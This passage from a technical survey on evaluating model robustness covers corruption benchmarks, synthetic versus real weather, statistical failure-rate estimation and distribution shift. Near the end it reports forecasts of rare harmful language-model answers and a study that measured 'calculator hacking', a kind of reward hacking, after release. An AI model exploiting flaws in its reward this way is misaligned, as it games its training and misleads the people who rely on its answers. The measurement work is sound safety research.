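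Prakash R and colleagues expect predictions to move when an important column changes a lot, so they regard a model with a very low score as possibly too simple. A high score may be justified, for example when a lending rule has a real threshold at a certain income. Because values are rounded, a column such as "number of children" changes only if the noise reaches at least half a child. A small-noise test may therefore leave the column untouched and make the model look perfectly stable there, so the researchers enlarge the noise for such columns. Correlated noise can still break strict rules, for example by producing a 25-year-old with twelve years in the same job.

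### Streams of sensor readings

The size of a change to a time series can be a misleading guide to how harmful it is. Shifting a heartbeat recording by a tenth of a second alters nearly every number in it but not the diagnosis. In *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021) imitate two faults of factory networks instead of measuring the distance between the original and altered series. Some network protocols neither resend lost messages nor put late ones back in order, so readings can go missing or arrive in the wrong sequence. The tester chooses what percentage of readings to drop or swap, and how far a swapped reading may move.

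Benedick and colleagues tried this with seven learning algorithms on 20 sets of sensor data and found large differences in robustness. They found no simple way to predict the damage without running every test. A real controller would detect a missing reading and estimate it, so the test that drops readings also fills each gap. It therefore measures the model and the gap-filling method together, and a factory that fills gaps differently may get a different result.

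### Corruptions that overlap

Robustness to one corruption can bring robustness to another, so results on fifteen corruptions may not be fifteen independent pieces of evidence. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this by training copies of a network on different corruptions. Suppose a standard network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy on blurred images, a copy trained on blur keeps 90%, and a copy trained on noise keeps 70%. Noise training then gives half the benefit of blur training. The overlapping score averages this fraction with the corresponding one for blur training tested on noisy images, and ranges from 0 for unrelated corruptions to 1 for identical ones.

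The noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression tests in ImageNet-C overlap considerably. The three noises, four blurs and pixelation alone make up eight of the fifteen corruptions, so a training method that helps with fine texture can greatly improve the average. One such method, ANT, lowered the corruption error by 21 points on those eight and by 5 points on the other seven.

Laugros and colleagues also found two corruptions that overlap with none of the fifteen. One adds a plain border around the image, and the other covers part of it with a plain square, roughly as a sticker on the lens might. Of four networks trained to be more robust, three did worse than the standard network on both corruptions. On the square, the network trained with a method called DeepAugment had a corruption error of 72%, compared with 63% for the standard network.

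They propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, keeps overlapping corruptions because similar scores can have different causes and need different repairs. This justifies testing for both a shaking camera and a badly focused one, for example, but not counting both in an average. Reporting each corruption separately would meet both concerns.

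### Training that resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. Developers may still use other *augmentations*, which are random changes to training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that developers can follow this rule and still train on similar corruptions. For example, overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, so a model can be trained on blur without the developer using ImageNet-C's blur program.

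They used a trained network's internal features to measure how closely 512 combinations of augmentations resembled each of fifteen corruptions. For twelve of the fifteen, closer resemblance was clearly associated with fewer errors (a rank correlation above 0.6). They then wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like ImageNet-C, with severities set to make them about equally hard for an ordinary network.

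| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

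Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost seven-eighths of its advantage. It matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but was four points worse on the new set. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error, so the new set is unlikely to be simply harder.

The losses may be larger than users would see in practice, because Mintun and colleagues chose dissimilar corruptions. Every method also kept some of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like any other data and holding back some that differ from those used in development. The four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for development don't serve this purpose, because they are too similar to the other fifteen.

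### Severity levels and lost labels

A severity level, such as "severity 3", is a setting in a program and need not correspond to any particular weather. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, states that its three levels, from mild to severe, do not come from measurements of real incidents. A check confirms that a measurable property of the images changes in the expected direction on average. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a driving benchmark, preset levels in an image library control the fog for cameras, while a physical measure of visibility controls the fog for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Both scales run from easy to hard, but the hard setting may represent different fog for each sensor.

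A test result given as a severity level is hard to apply to a real place. Suppose fog cuts visibility at a port to 100 metres every winter, and a crane's camera system passes a fog test at severity 3. Nobody can tell whether the system can handle the port's fog until someone works out what visibility severity 3 represents. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that interpret satellite and aerial images, partly addresses this problem by setting its noise separately for each type of sensor.

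Strong corruptions can also make the label wrong. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest ImageNet-C severity because the damage often hides the object. If an image of a frog is so damaged that nobody can see the frog, a different answer is hardly a fault in the model, but the mCE still counts it as an error. *Beyond Accuracy* includes a dataset where the task is to mark clouds. The study doesn't add artificial clouds to these images, because the original labels would then be wrong and a model that correctly marked a new cloud would lose points. When it is less clear whether the label still holds, a tester can show the altered images to people and keep only those they still label correctly.

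### How well artificial weather matches real weather

Researchers can calibrate a corruption by comparing its appearance with real images. *CrowdCC* requires each level of its artificial rain and snow to lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images on two measured properties. It does not check whether the models that do best in artificial rain also do best in real rain. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses a jury of vision-language models. The jury accepted 93.3% of real rain images as rain, and the same share of artificial ones from the best generator. For snow, two generators scored 92.5%, slightly above the 91.7% for real images.

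Realistic-looking corruptions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on artificially corrupted street images, at severity 3, with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The models label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, and had trained on ordinary street images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

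| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The artificial snow did not look like real snow to a human observer, but it predicted the models' scores best. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption lightens images.

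Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. That is reasonable for the average but not for fog, and even the average's correlation of 0.759 accounts for only 58% of the variation between models. A correlation also doesn't establish how far a model's score will fall. If three models score 70, 72 and 74 in artificial snow and 40, 44 and 48 in real snow, the correlation is perfect, but the artificial test overstates every score by at least 26 points. A developer can use such a test to choose between models, but needs real images to support a claim with a stated tolerance.

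Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, collected data for comparing simulated disturbances with real ones. They drove about 700 kilometres around Beijing in winter with a camera, lidar and radar, and recorded faults such as a misted lens and misalignment between camera and lidar data caused by speed bumps. They then simulated counterparts with four published toolkits. The simulated and recorded scenes differ noticeably. For example, real snow also settles on the sensors and on other cars, which earlier simulations left out.

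Spraying real water avoids some of these problems, but it needs calibration too. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report earlier measurements at a German test site where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. In their own facility, they measured the rain at 45 points under a single "drizzle" setting. Average intensity ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour between parallel paths in a strip 2.4 metres wide, and much of the spray consisted of drops smaller and slower than those in real rain.

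They then placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the number and strength of the reflections with recordings from real rain. Two of the six paths matched the real recordings best. On the two wettest paths, the readings were near or below the bottom of the real range, and on the other two the lidar picked up too many points. A test car that moved a metre sideways could therefore get a different result with the same model and control-panel setting.

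## Estimating how often a model will fail

Worst-case accuracy is the same for a model that misreads a noisy photograph once in a billion tries and one that misreads it once in ten, but anyone who expects only random noise would much prefer the first.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) measure the probability that a model breaks a stated requirement. They argue that most practical applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that failures are rare. For example, a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car will almost certainly make some mistakes, and its maker still has to decide whether it is safe to use.

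A model's failure rate depends on the assumed distribution of inputs and perturbations. A model that fails once in a billion tries may fail once in a hundred when the noise is stronger.

### What a test without failures establishes

The simplest method is to draw test cases at random and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

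$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. The same arithmetic limits the radius that randomised smoothing can certify.

Trials are independent if the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in the next. Suppose the 3,000 trials are frames from 30 videos, and the frames within each video are so alike that the model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. More frames from the same videos would not lower it. A chatbot test made up of 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions could have the same problem.

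Reusing test cases also undermines the bound. If a developer fixes the model after each failure and reruns the same 3,000 cases until they all pass, the final run is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new cases, because the developer has fitted the model to the old ones.

### Reaching rare failures through near misses

Random testing becomes hopeless when failures are extremely rare. *Multilevel splitting* needs far fewer trials because it also learns from near misses. It requires a score for how close each input comes to causing a failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so the model fails when the difference reaches zero. In a typical set-up, Webb and colleagues proceed as follows:

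1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and score them.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random to get back to 10,000 inputs.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The rules for accepting steps keep the copies close to a random sample of the inputs above that level.
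5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

Each level is an event nested inside the previous one. If it takes six levels to reach failure, and an input that has reached one level has a 0.1 chance of reaching the next, the probability of failure is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. Twelve such levels would reach one in a trillion for about twice the work, whereas plain random testing would need a million times as many trials.

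Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties of this network, 172 have counterexamples. Splitting correctly determined whether each of the 500 had one. Plain sampling missed the counterexamples for eight of the 172, even with ten billion samples per estimate. It also took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for splitting.

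Finding no failure with splitting does not prove that the model never fails. If a model never fails, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and reports a rate of zero once its estimate falls below a preset minimum. The small random steps might also never reach failures in an isolated region with no near misses leading to it.

### The CLEVER score

CLEVER also uses random samples, but it estimates the size of the smallest change that could alter a classifier's answer instead of a failure rate. Like Murray's method for proving robustness, it divides the predicted class's lead by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink, but it estimates this rate where Murray computes a limit on it.

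The algorithm in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) picks random points around an image in batches, measures the slope of the lead at each point, and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and uses its upper end to estimate the steepest slope in the region. The resulting score cannot exceed the radius of the sampled region.

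*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how a fragile model can get a high CLEVER score. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The model's output is then flat almost everywhere, with jumps where the rounded value changes. Random points almost always land on the flat parts, so the measured slope is zero and CLEVER gives the highest possible score.

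CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow avoids this restriction by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, random points still miss them, and nothing in CLEVER's output shows that this has happened. Goodfellow points out that an estimate of a bound, which is what CLEVER produces, is not itself a bound.

When a step hides the slope, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, compute it through a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did when they attacked thermometer encoding. This works if the tester knows which step is hiding the slope. The ISO/IEC draft allows metrics of this kind only for comparing models, but masking the slope can make a fragile model rank above a sturdier one.

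### Weighting failures by actual use

Suppose a security camera's detection model misses 0.1% of people by day and 5% at night (the figures are invented). In the test set, 95% of the images come from daytime. At the site where the camera will work, 60% do. The overall failure rates are

$$\text{test:}\quad 0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 5\% = 0.345\%,$$
$$\text{deployment:}\quad 0.60 \times 0.1\% + 0.40 \times 5\% = 2.06\%.$$

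The model fails six times as often in deployment as in the test because the mix of day and night images is different. Its failure rate for each kind of image is the same in both. How often each kind of input occurs in actual use is called the *operational profile*. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, the model is good enough only where less than about 18% of the images are taken at night.

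The test mix also makes the night rate hard to measure. A test set of 3,000 images with this mix has only 150 night images. If the model fails on eight of those, the 95% confidence interval for the night rate runs from about 2% to 10%, so the deployment rate could be between about 1% and 4%. The tester would do better to collect equal numbers of day and night images and weight the two rates afterwards.

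Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, use this kind of weighting for combinations of places, weather, noise and attacks. They store the results for each scenario, so an assessor can recalculate the overall risk for a new site without running the model again. They also weight each error by the damage it could cause. For a self-driving car, missing a pedestrian is worse if the model has marked the pedestrian's location as drivable.

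A tester can also divide the inputs much more finely than into day and night. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, split the input space into small cells, estimate the failure rate $\lambda_i$ in each cell, and weight it by the probability $w_i$ that an input in actual use falls in that cell:

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i.$$

In a test of this method on a classifier with two inputs and 62,500 cells, the average failure rate across cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised it to 0.49%, because inputs were common near the border between the classes, where most mistakes occur.

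The 97.5% upper bound was also 0.49% after rounding, but the model misclassified 1.80% of the test data. The method assumes that the available data represent actual use. If they do, the test error should estimate the same quantity. The gap may come partly from how Zhao and colleagues label cells that contain no data. They take a majority vote of the model's own answers in each of these cells, so a cell in which the model is always wrong counts as perfect. They acknowledge that this relies on a strong assumption about the model's accuracy.

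Photographs have far too many cells to check, so for CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers and tested only the 23,000 most common cells. The estimated failure rate was 23.4%, higher than the test error of 8.5%, because small changes to many of the images led to errors. They give no confidence bound for this estimate.

An operational profile can also guide attacks. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers who ignore the profile may waste effort on adversarial examples that users rarely encounter. They propose searching instead for examples that are relatively likely to occur.

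### Forecasting from small samples of prompts

A chatbot may answer billions of requests, so a behaviour too rare to appear in a test of a million prompts can still occur many times in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviour from prompts on which the model has not yet failed. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on one try may get a harmful one on another. The researchers call the chance that a given prompt gets a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*, $p$.

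The researchers convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Based on extreme-value theory, they expect the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score to fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises among the riskiest prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

An invented example shows what this means for the probabilities. Here, each tenfold increase in rarity halves the exponent.

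| How rare the prompt is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-8}$ | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-2}$ | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-1}$ | Forecast |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, none would be likely to produce a harmful answer, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce one about 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

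Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time with the straight-line method and 72% of the time with the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across up to 500,000 prompts. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

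These errors are small enough for a warning that a behaviour may appear, but too large for a claim that needs a narrow margin of error. Most of the tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, so they missed other wordings. The researchers also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, but prompts from real users and attackers may not follow it.

### Later tests of such forecasts

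Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real user prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They give several reasons why a forecast can miss. The ten highest scores vary by chance, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true relationship may also curve away from the straight line, in either direction. Most troubling, the test may lack a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that reliably works, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, and there may be no sign of it in the other prompts.

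Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that forecasts of their failures are more accurate. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In a version without one, the forecast improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

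Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) avoid extrapolation by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they take conversations with an earlier model, remove the last answer from each, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad answers as their forecast and compare it with the rate of misbehaviour after release.

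For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated their method after the release. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly too. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same. However, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

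The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which a model exploits flaws in how training rewards its answers. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Representative prompts are therefore not enough for an accurate forecast if the system around the model differs from the one in real use.

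The method also cannot measure very rare behaviour. By the zero-failure rule, a sample of 100,000 conversations with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.003%, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI therefore describes the method as an addition to its targeted tests and red teaming.

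### When the choice of distribution decides the answer

If a proof shows that no change in a perturbation set can cause an error, the failure rate over that set is zero no matter how often each change occurs. Once a model fails on some inputs, its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a form of multilevel splitting to estimate how often a language model gives extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. To define the distribution of prompts precisely, they used a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of word fragments. The estimates changed substantially when they used a different second model, because it produced different prompts. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions,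 not as estimates of what users will see.

An attacker can choose the distribution of inputs. A burglar who knows that the security camera works badly in the dark will come at night, so the relevant miss rate is 5% rather than 2.06%. If the burglar also finds a coat that the model never recognises as part of a person, the rate could approach 100%. Only a worst-case search has much chance of finding that coat before the burglar does. If the same camera only counts visitors, nobody has a reason to avoid detection, and 2.06% is the right figure as long as 60% of the images come from daytime.

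## Comparing models on newly collected data

A tester who has no reliable estimate of the distribution of future inputs can collect new data and run existing models on it. By running many models on the same new data, the tester can also check whether the model that was best on the old data is still best.

### Rebuilding two well-known test sets

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had tuned models on both benchmarks for almost ten years, so high scores might have come partly from adapting to those particular test images.

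For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new pictures from the same source collection, matched the original mix of search keywords and labelled the pictures themselves. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. They then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, grids of 48 pictures and asked them to pick every picture of, say, a goldfish. The share of workers who pick an image is its *selection frequency*. At least ten workers judged each image, and the researchers chose ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

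Every model did worse on the new images.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The ranking hardly changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, the fourth came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

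Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the sampling error was about one point. Years of tuning on the old images could explain them, but then the latest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On ImageNet, the accuracies in percent lay close to the line

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2,$$

so each point gained on the old set brought about 1.1 points on the new one. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's old score by a similar amount.

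They also built a version of the new ImageNet set from the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency. Average accuracy on that version was 2.1 points higher than on the original set, while on the matched version it was 11.8 points lower. Both versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, so the size of a drop on new data can depend heavily on how the tester selects the images.

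### How much of the drop came from the selection

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching step made the new images harder. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency, and images with the same estimate can have different true frequencies, on average, if they come from different collections.

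Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of workers would pick a clear image and 60% would pick an unclear one. Clear images make up 80% of the original test set, because its makers had already filtered it, but only 20% of the new candidates. If eight out of ten workers picked an image, the chance that it is clear is 86% if it comes from the original set but only 29% if it is a new candidate. The new candidate is more likely to be an unclear image that, by chance, more workers picked than expected. Matching the two sets on the share of workers who picked each image would therefore fill the new set with harder images.

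To check, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained, so by all three estimates, image selection accounts for about half the drop or more.

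The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 in their analysis to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the later models may not have an extra advantage on new images. But heavy adaptation to the old test images should have pushed the slope well below 1, so Recht and colleagues' main argument against it largely holds.

### Effective robustness

When accuracies lie on a line, a tester can separate a model's robustness from its general quality. Suppose the line for ordinary models predicts 70% on new data for a model that scores 80% on the old. A model that scores 80% on the old data and 74% on the new has dropped by 6 points, but it is 4 points better than predicted. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this surplus *effective robustness*:

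$$\rho = A_{\text{new}} - \beta(A_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on new data that the line predicts. They fit the line only to models trained without any special method for improving robustness.

A method with positive effective robustness may still not be worth using, because it can lower accuracy on the new data. Suppose an ordinary model scores 80% on the original test and 70% on the new data. A developer retrains it to resist attacks, and it then scores 65% and 56%. If the line predicts 52%, its effective robustness is again 4 points, but its accuracy on the new data has fallen by 14. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is accuracy on the new data with the method minus accuracy without it. On a test with the hardest of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points,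 but those based on the ResNet-50 network had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

The line fits better when accuracies are converted to standard deviations on the bell curve with $\Phi^{-1}$, the function used for randomised smoothing. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Give each classifier a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy $A$ satisfies

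$$\Phi^{-1}(A) = \frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}.$$

Converted accuracy is a linear function of a classifier's skill on any test set, so classifiers' converted accuracies on two test sets lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. If the new images are harder on average but their difficulty has the same spread, every classifier's converted accuracy falls by the same amount.

The two CIFAR-10 models in the table fit this pattern almost exactly. The best network lost 2.9 percentage points and the older method lost 12.5, but both fell by about 0.45 standard deviations. Recht and colleagues say that robustness improves with accuracy, which is true when the drop is measured in percentage points. On the converted scale, the better network was no more resistant to the new images, and it lost fewer points because fewer of its images were near the borderline.

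### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues used effective robustness to check whether the artificial tests in earlier sections predict performance on new, unaltered images. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including PGD attacks, seven natural shifts, and corruptions such as noise and fog. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet set correlated at only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

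These figures are compatible with the correlation of 0.759 between artificial corruptions and real bad weather found by Agnihotri and colleagues, who compared plain scores. A generally better model tends to score higher on both tests, and Taori and colleagues removed that shared advantage before comparing. Their new images also did not differ from the old ones in any way that resembles fog or noise. A corruption test can therefore help someone choose a model for bad weather but be a poor guide to performance on other new photographs.

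Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. One network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on new datasets, while another trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute the broad conclusion that gains on artificial tests do not carry over to natural shifts. They collected four new datasets, each with a different kind of natural shift. The table gives their results on two of them for ResNet-50 trained with and without augmented images.

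| New data | Training | Error on familiar data | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Same | DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| French shopfronts, after training on North American ones | Ordinary | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Same | AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| Same | DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% |

On the renditions, augmentation cut errors by more than ten points without improving performance on ordinary photographs, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Every method that helped with ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also helped on a third dataset, of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. But augmentation gave almost no improvement on the French shopfronts. On a fourth dataset, of clothes, changes in size, viewpoint and zoom made every model less accurate, and no method helped more than its ordinary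 accuracy would predict.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks. That fits the results on blur and renditions, where the natural shift alters texture and fine detail, as the artificial changes do. It doesn't fit the results on images from France, where the buildings themselves look different. Taori and colleagues also tested the augmented network on the renditions and confirm a large effective robustness (11.2 points). The two teams' measurements agree better than their conclusions do, and they show that how well robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones depends on whether both affect the same features of the image.

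### Accuracy on the line

The rebuilt test sets differed only slightly from the originals, so the straight line might have been peculiar to them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for it under larger shifts, with more than 3,000 trained models. Some of their data came from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts arise in real applications:

- FMoW contains satellite images. Models train on images from 2002 to 2013 and take the new test on images from 2016 to 2018, where their score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.
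- iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The new test uses cameras in places absent from the training data.
- Camelyon17 contains patches of breast-cancer tissue. The new test uses slides from another hospital, which stains and scans tissue differently.

The share of variation that the line accounts for, $R^2$, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet set and 0.984 for the satellite images. For the wildlife cameras, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet but only 0.536 among models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. On the CIFAR-10 reproduction, changing the type of model, its size, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

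Older theory only bounds the gap between the two accuracies, using a measure of distance between the two distributions. If the distance is large, the bound allows nearly any pair of accuracies. A line that fits well is more useful because it allows a forecast even when the drop in accuracy is large. For example, an assessor who already has the line for satellite images can estimate a new model's accuracy on recent images from its accuracy on old ones.

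Miller and colleagues prove that a line should appear in a simplified setting with two classes, each a round cloud of points. The shift may move the clouds and change their width, but it must not depend on the models. Their proof suggests three cases in which models may depart from the line. If an attacker picks the shift after looking at the models, two models with the same accuracy on the old data can have very different accuracy on the new data. If a model's earlier training data contained information about the shift, the model can lie above the line. If the shift changes the correlations between pixels, the line may disappear. They checked the last prediction on CIFAR-10. With plain random noise, $R^2$ was 0.44. With noise that had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, it was 0.93.

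The line relates accuracy on two versions of one task, so it doesn't show that a better ImageNet model is better at every task. Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy closely tracks accuracy on many other image benchmarks after retraining. But when Fang and colleagues tested models on six practical datasets in 2023, including images from wildlife cameras and satellites, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. A company that inspects crops from the air should therefore compare candidate models on its own images.

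The TableShift benchmark serves a similar purpose to WILDS, but for tabular data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares nine models, pretrained on many tables, either real or artificial, on three TableShift datasets with geographic, socioeconomic and other shifts. All nine were less accurate on the shifted data. The models pretrained on real tables did best there, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of the others, so their lead seems to come from higher accuracy on unshifted data. Three datasets are too few to establish that this holds for tabular data in general.

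### When the best model on old data is not the best on new data

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship between a model's accuracy on tissue from the hospitals it was trained on and its accuracy on tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

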